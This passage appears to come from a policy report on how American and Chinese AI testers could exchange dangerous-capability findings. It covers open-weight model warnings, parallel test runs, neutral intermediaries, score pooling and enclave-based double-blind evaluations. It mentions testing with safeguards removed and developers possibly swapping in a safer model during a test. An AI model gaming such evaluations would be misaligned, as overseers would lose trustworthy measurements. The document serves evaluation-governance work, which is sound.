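A warning consists of a model's name and a brief description of what the model can do. If an American tester warns China about a Chinese open-weight model, the warning reveals almost nothing about American models, though it may reveal a little about the tester's skill. The main risk is that criminals will learn which model to download, so the tester should warn the developer privately before publishing anything.

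MacCarthy and Schonander give the example of a published evaluation that found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refuses requests for help making biological weapons less reliably than American models do. A warning about what the model can do once users have removed its safeguards would be more useful.

Chan proposes sharing information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts and the models' outputs. Examples of successful misuse would often fail the hazard test, but a description of the activity might pass. At the October event he recommended "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Warnings about open-weight models could start the same way.

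### The seven candidates compared

| Form | Hazard | Capability insight | Legal obstacles | Use to the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common terms | None | None | None once published | Prevents misreadings, but describes no model |
| Threat taxonomy | Low if the steps are broad | Very low | Entries based on intelligence are secret | Shows what a score measures |
| Methods | Low for routine ones, high for jailbreaks | Low for routine ones, high for new elicitation | Few for published methods; private ones may need a licence | High for testers |
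| Stand-in tasks | Low in biology, higher in cyber | Low | Few for published tasks | Depends on how well skills carry over |
| Parallel run | Low | Low for released models, high for unreleased ones | A Chinese government body needs to review the scores | High if both sides follow one procedure |
| Verdict in bands | Low | Low for released models, moderate for unreleased ones | American verdict blocked if the threshold is secret; Chinese one may be a work secret | Moderate |
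| Open-weight warning | Low if private, moderate if public | Very low if the model is the receiver's | Few, if it contains no new software flaw | High before the developer releases the weights |

Terms, a broad taxonomy and published methods are safe enough to exchange now. Parallel runs and bands should cover only released models, at least at first. A warning about an open-weight model is the most specific of the seven options, but sharing it would harm the sender less than sharing a band for an unreleased model.

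### Two messages, line by line

Suppose American and Chinese testers follow an agreed specification to write their own versions of the two invented tests described earlier. The American model scores 61% on the biological test, where American biologists average 55%, and completes the cyberattack in two of ten attempts. The Chinese model scores 52%, where Chinese biologists average 50%, and never completes the attack. Both sides send their messages on an agreed day.

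| Line | American message | Chinese message |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A closed model, on sale for at least three months | An open-weight model, with its name |
| Biological result | Within ten points of practising biologists | Within ten points of practising biologists |
| Biological verdict | We cannot rule out serious help to a novice | We cannot rule out serious help to a novice |
| Biological method | Safeguards off, web search allowed, best of five answers | The same |
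| Cyber result | Completed the attack in one to five of ten attempts | Completed the attack in none of ten attempts |
| Cyber method | Safeguards off, command line, agreed time limit | The same |
| Advice | Small companies should expect attacks that need little human help | Testers should repeat the cyber test after retraining the model |

The testers remove six things:

- **Exact scores.** Without them, neither side can see that the American model beat its biologists by six points and the Chinese model by only two. Little of use to defenders disappears, because chance alone could move a score of 61% on 300 questions by about 5.5 points either way (1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 300) ≈ 0.055).
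- **Scores by category.** They would show a developer where its rival is weak and might point an attacker towards the tasks a model does best.
- **The American model's name.** This makes it slightly harder to track one company's progress, though a Chinese analyst could probably guess. The Chinese message includes the name because anyone can download the model and check the result.
- **The design of the scaffolds.** Good ones help a rival improve its own models, and unpublished ones may need an export licence.
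- **The questions and the network layout.** They could help an attacker, and a developer could train on them.
- **The transcripts.** The American ones contain two complete attacks and show how the model works through a problem. If a transcript from either side contained an unpatched flaw, the testers should tell the software's maker, not the other government.

The number of attempts has to stay in the shared finding. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time (0.8^10), so the Chinese message does not show that the model can't carry out the attack.

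The law can still block either message. The American testers couldn't send theirs if the cyber test was part of the new classified process, and a Chinese government body would have to review its own message before sending it.

### Why a receiver might not believe a verdict

A Chinese official who reads the American cyber result could suspect Washington of understating it to hide its lead, or of overstating it to frighten Beijing into restricting open-weight models. The American testers might also have made an honest mistake in elicitation. The official can't check the score by satellite. Michael O'Hanlon, who wrote one of the Brookings essays, points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large physical footprint that makes traditional weapons easier to monitor.

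The official would have more reason to believe an admission than a denial, because a capable model can easily fail a test when elicitation is weak, but a model that completes a 20-step attack must be capable of it. Published rules also help. SecureBio publishes the principles it follows in every assessment, so readers know what to expect of its reports. Even so, *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) describes Brookings' long-running dialogue with Tsinghua as resting on mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and official testers would probably have to work on the same basis.

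A parallel run can remove some of the doubt, especially if both sides first test an open-weight model that each can download. Suppose the American testers score this shared model at 40% and the Chinese testers score it at 46%. The American testers then score their own model at 70%, and the Chinese testers score theirs at 55%, an apparent gap of 15 points. Because the Chinese procedure scored the shared model six points higher, the American procedure might have given the Chinese model only about 49%, so the real gap may be nearer 21 points. This assumes that the six-point difference carries over from one model to another, which it may not. NTI (2026) warns that changes to either the system's set-up or the test procedure can alter a result.

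Testing a shared model shows how far the two countries' procedures agree. It does not show whether either side tested its best model, or tried as hard with its own model as with the shared one. Even an honestly reported score cannot rule out that the model memorised answers in training, or establish how dangerous the model is in real life.

The American half of a parallel run is also harder to check, because Chinese testers can't download the closed American models or switch off their filters. Chinese officials may want something to make up for this, such as a fuller description of the American method.

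### Is anything safe to share worth having?

A sceptic could say that whatever passes the four tests is too limited to change anyone's decisions. This is largely true of bands for American models already on sale, because system cards contain most of the same information. Common terms alone also don't change decisions.

A limited finding can matter a great deal if it arrives before an irreversible decision. Open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released", according to the report by Bengio and colleagues, as quoted in China Daily. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of releasing the model, and a warning in that time could have affected the decision to publish them. Any such warning had to be limited, because outside testers couldn't yet download the model.

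In an example with invented numbers, a Chinese developer in the same position would lose 1 unit by delaying the release of its weights for two weeks, while releasing a dangerous model unprepared would cause a loss of 20 units. If the delay would prevent the larger loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. The developer puts that chance at 3%, so it plans to release on time.

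CAISI then sends the developer one sentence: "Your model completed our simulated network attack without human help." The developer distrusts CAISI and thinks it would be only twice as likely to send this warning about a dangerous model as about a safe one. Even so, the warning doubles the odds of danger from 3:97 to 6:97, a chance of about 5.8%, so the developer should now wait. It can reach that decision without the transcript, the scaffold or the exact score, and without trusting CAISI very much.

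In this example, the two-week delay would help only if the developer used it to reduce the dangerous ability itself or to help defenders prepare, since extra safeguards could be removed. Z.ai helped defenders prepare to some extent when it gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3. The developer would also have to see the warning as advice rather than an American attempt to slow down a competitor, which may depend on who delivers it.

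## Could a neutral third party pass findings on?

A Chinese developer that would ignore a warning from CAISI might listen to one from Singapore. In the earlier example, the developer thought CAISI was twice as likely to warn about a dangerous model as about a safe one, so CAISI's warning raised its estimate of the danger only from 3% to about 5.8%. Suppose testers in Singapore repeat the test and get the same result, and the developer thinks they are five times as likely to warn about a dangerous model as about a safe one. Their warning alone would raise its estimate from 3% to about 13% (from odds of 3:97 to 15:97). If they only forwarded CAISI's warning, the developer would still be relying on CAISI's test and would have little reason to change its mind.

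### What an intermediary could do

An intermediary could hide who sent a finding. NASA does this for pilots in the United States by removing their names from safety reports before the aviation regulator sees the reports. Hiding the sender would work quite well for findings about Chinese open-weight models, because American, British and Japanese institutes have tested them and an anonymous warning could come from any of the three. It would hardly work for findings about an unreleased American model, since few testers outside the United States could have had access to it.

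A neutral third party could also hold test questions that neither side will give the other. ISED considers impartial third parties well suited to keeping private test sets. Suppose American and Chinese specialists each write 150 biology questions and give them to the intermediary, which runs all 300 on both countries' models. If the American model scores 70% on the American questions and 50% on the Chinese ones, while the Chinese model scores about the same on both, some of the American questions may have been in the American model's training data. Neither government could discover this with its own questions alone. But one office would then hold both countries' sensitive questions, which would make it a target for spies.

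Biosecurity has a working example of this kind of custody. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues published a paper on how AI could help people evade the screening of synthetic DNA orders. They left out the sensitive data and deposited it with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, which vets the people who ask to see it.

Finally, an intermediary could vouch for a method without passing on any scores. Its staff could watch American and Chinese testers run the same public test on the same open-weight model and confirm that both followed the agreed procedure.

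### Why two contributors are too few

Pooling means combining several results so that nobody can see who contributed what. Suppose the intermediary asks each government for its best model's score on a cyber test and publishes only the average. The American score is 70, the Chinese score is 50 and the average is 60. The Americans double the average and subtract their own score: 2 × 60 − 70 = 50. The Chinese do the same and get 70. Each side has learned the other's score, just as if they had exchanged scores openly.

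With *n* contributors and an average *M*, a contributor whose own score is *x* can work out only the total of the others' scores, *n* × *M* − *x*. Suppose Britain, Japan and Singapore join with scores of 60, 62 and 58, which leaves the average at 60. The Americans can calculate that the other four scores add up to 230, but this hides the Chinese score only as long as they don't know the other three. If those three governments tell Washington their scores, the Americans can subtract 180 from 230 and get 50 again. China, with no partners in the pool to tell it their scores, learns only that the others averaged 62.5. A pool made up mostly of American partners would therefore protect the American score much better than the Chinese one.

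Pooling companies' results instead of governments' would help a little. If five American and five Chinese companies contributed, a government that knew its own companies' scores could calculate the average for the other country's companies, but not their individual scores.

Changes in membership can also reveal a score. If five members average 60 and the average rises to 62 when a sixth joins, with the other scores unchanged, the new member scored 6 × 62 − 5 × 60 = 72.

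The intermediary could add a random error to the average before publishing it. If that error is typically 5 points, a government that doubles the average to work out its rival's score also doubles the error, so its estimate is typically off by 10 points. However, if the scores barely change and the intermediary draws a new random error every quarter, the government can average its estimates. After four reports, the typical error of that averaged estimate falls to 5 points (10 / √4).

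Under differential privacy, a mathematical method for deciding how much noise to add, small pools need more noise than large ones. The amount depends on how far one contributor could move the published result. On a scale from 0 to 100, one contributor can move the average by 50 points in a pool of two, 10 points in a pool of ten, and 1 point in a pool of a hundred. At a commonly used level of protection, the noise is on average as large as that movement. With two contributors, a published average of 60 could easily be wrong by 50 points, which makes it useless. A pool of a hundred would need much less noise, but there aren't a hundred developers of leading models.

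Replacing the average with a yes-or-no answer doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the intermediary announces only whether at least one of the two countries has a model that passes a test. If the American model passes and the Chinese one doesn't, the answer is "yes". China knows its own model failed, so it can infer that the American one passed, while the United States learns nothing about the Chinese model. If the intermediary instead announces whether both models passed, the answer is "no", and only the United States learns the other country's result. Negotiators would have to check the wording closely because it can determine which country gains information.

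Pooling works better for facts that many organisations hold, such as how often companies block attempts to misuse their models, but it can't hide how two leading countries compare.

### The candidates

Singapore is the most promising place to look for an intermediary. China Focus treats Singapore's April 2025 conference on AI safety research as evidence that both sides accept a third country as host. The conference led to the Singapore Consensus, which 88 people from 11 countries signed. Chinese experts also took part in a regional challenge to find faults in AI models, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*.

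The government's testing body, Singapore AISI, has some experience of running one test in several countries. Its paper *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions a challenge with participants from 14 countries, and a joint test with South Korea's institute that checked whether AI agents can do routine work without leaking data. This work is very different from testing for biological or cyber misuse, so Singapore AISI would probably need outside specialists. Chinese officials might also worry about Singapore's close defence ties with the United States.

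Singapore AISI belongs to an international network of ten government testing bodies. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the other members as institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025, the network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

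China is not a member of the network, which MacCarthy and Schonander regret. Joining would not give it access to everything, because the members don't share everything. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Members would probably share less with a Chinese institute than with Kenya's or Japan's.

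Two scientific panels include experts from both countries, but neither is designed to handle secrets. The International AI Safety Report has an advisory panel with nominees from 30 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Its members advise the report's chair and promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* (2025). The UN General Assembly created the other panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026, so an American agency is unlikely to give the panel anything confidential. Either panel could still explain publicly why an American and a Chinese test produced different results.

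China has its own candidate, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua reports that by 9 November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. The foreign ministry said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and on building skills in developing countries, and did not mention testing models.

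American officials would have trouble treating WAICO as neutral. Its founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran agreed to join in August. No G7 or EU country was among the 29 original signatories, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join shortly before the Shenzhen summit. Even if Washington accepted, it couldn't safely give WAICO a finding it wanted to keep from Russia or Iran. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep WAICO separate from the bilateral talks.

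The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) shows how rivals can share cyber warnings. Its hundreds of members include China's national emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, and the American agency CISA. FIRST maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that specify who may see a message. A red label restricts it to the named recipients, amber to people in their organisations and clients who need it, and green to the wider security community. Anyone may see a message marked "clear". AI testers could adopt these labels now. But the labels depend on trusting recipients to follow them, and CNCERT/CC already gives a Ministry of State Security bureau access to its vulnerability reports.

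IBBIS has useful experience in biology because it has to decide which outsiders may see sensitive data. It works mainly on screening DNA orders, so it would probably be better at keeping a biological question set than at evaluating a model.

| Candidate | Who belongs | Who might distrust it | What it could reasonably hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore AISI | Singapore's government | China, because of Singapore's ties to the United States | Test questions and warnings about open-weight models |
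| International testing network | Nine countries and the EU, without China | China | Methods; private results only among members |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts, with an advisory panel from 30 nations and three organisations | Few, since it relies on open research | Published findings |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | The United States | Published findings |
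| WAICO | 38 founding members, without the United States | The United States and its allies | Common terms and training material |
| FIRST | Incident response teams from both countries and many others | Either side, for unpatched flaws | Labelled cyber warnings |
| IBBIS | An independent non-profit organisation | Unclear for AI tests | Biological questions and restricted data |

### Is UK AISI too close to Washington?

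UK AISI has more experience testing for biological and cyber misuse than any other candidate in the table. But it tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, its American counterpart, and it lists an earlier joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. A Chinese official would also know that Britain and the United States routinely share intelligence.

Britain has tried to present itself as something other than America's junior partner. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work on AI security with other "middle powers", according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But the examples she gave, France, Germany and Canada, are all American allies.

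UK AISI can be accurate without being neutral. The Kimi K3 report gave the number of attempts and listed the ways in which the simulated network was easier than a real target, so Chinese readers could judge the result for themselves. But a neutral intermediary must also be willing to keep one side's secrets from the other. If a Chinese tester told UK AISI about an unpublished result in confidence, the tester would have to assume that Washington might find out. The joint test of Kimi K3 made this existing problem harder to overlook.

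UK AISI could still be useful as a second tester. If it downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, repeated CAISI's test independently and got the same result, the developer would have better evidence than CAISI's word. Singapore AISI would be more convincing than UK AISI in this role if it had the necessary specialists.

### Tests that hide the model and the questions

It is hard for an intermediary to test a closed model privately, because the company can read any questions sent through its ordinary online service and will probably refuse to hand over a copy of the model. *Double-blind* tests are meant to replace the trusted intermediary with a machine.

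Most of them use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts data in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check the fingerprint against the software they agreed to.
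3. The developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the code the other wants to run. A side may hide parts of its code if the hidden parts can use only functions that can't send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they have chosen.

Google announced the first such test of a leading company's private model in August 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is small by Google's standards and ran on one Nvidia H100 chip. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. The questions covered biological and chemical hazards and cyberattacks, among other subjects. Singapore AISI ran its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.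 In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that the method could become particularly important in cybersecurity and government testing.

This was a large step forward from an earlier trial by UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software. In that trial, GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for the secret model, and the biology questions were also public, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). Trask and colleagues add that the trial used only five rows of the question set. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has since agreed to work with OpenMined on similar evaluations.

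The Google test still required a good deal of trust in Google. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against them. Here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the fingerprint. Some of its code used private components that AVERI couldn't inspect. AVERI accepted this, which may be reasonable for an American non-profit, but a Chinese ministry probably wouldn't.

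Moving the computer to a neutral country would ease concerns about the cloud company but not about the chips. Nvidia and Intel, which made the protected hardware in the Google test, are American, and Chinese officials could suspect a backdoor. American officials would have the same worry about Chinese chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre trusted by rival governments, but warns that they might need years of joint work to become confident in the hardware.

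Model size is another limit, because the largest models need many chips working together and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended their method to such clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise describes enclaves as better suited, for now, to limited tasks on a single chip. A cyber range would be even harder, because the whole simulated network would also have to run in a protected environment.

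Cryptography can reduce the need to trust a chip maker, but computing this way is much slower. In secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a fragment of the data that is meaningless on its own, and they calculate the answer together. One 2023 system, PUMA, took about five minutes to produce one token with a model of seven billion parameters, which is small today. At that speed, answering the invented biological test's 300 questions once, at 200 tokens per answer, would take about 208 days.

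A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) uses such proofs to show that a company ran the model it claims to have run, while keeping the model's parameters secret. This would stop a company from quietly substituting a safer model during a test. But it doesn't hide the test questions from the company. It is also slow. Wang estimates that even on a graphics processor, a proof for the smallest version of GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes if the computer worked through the layers one at a time.

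A Chinese tester couldn't impose cryptographic or hardware protections on an American developer. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 defences for AI services in *From Models to Services*, a survey led from Peking University. They found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider without the provider's cooperation. Trask and colleagues had willing partners, but still found that legal agreements and code review delayed them more than computing did.

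These methods also can't hide what the result reveals. If a double-blind test gave both governments the average of their two scores, each could still work out the other's. In the Google test, AVERI received the model's answers and graded them. A Chinese tester in AVERI's position would get text from a closed American model. That text could be used for distillation and might need an export licence. The two sides could put an automatic grader inside the enclave and release only a score band. That would protect the answers but make it harder for the testers to catch grading mistakes.

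### American law follows the finding

A finding that contains controlled American technology stays subject to American export rules in Singapore, and passing it from there to Shanghai counts as a re-export. If the sender knows from the start that the technology is only passing through Singapore, the law treats the first step as an export to China. Sharing it with a Chinese citizen on the Singapore institute's staff can also count as a re-export to China. Most scores and published methods fall outside these rules, so they don't need to go through Singapore.

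FIRST ran into this problem in 2019, when it suspended the Chinese company Huawei, citing changes to American export rules. FIRST is based in the United States, but an intermediary elsewhere would face similar limits on any controlled American technology it received.

Secrecy rules also apply when findings go through a third party. A government that receives classified American material normally needs US consent to pass it on. China's ban on telling overseas organisations about undisclosed software flaws covers Singapore AISI as well as CAISI.

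The intermediary has much more freedom to share its own findings. Singapore's testers, for example, could download a Chinese open-weight model, write their own questions and warn the developer about what they find without sending any American technology to China. They would have to avoid using a controlled American scaffold for the test, and they would need enough skill to find the danger themselves, which is harder than passing on someone else's findings.
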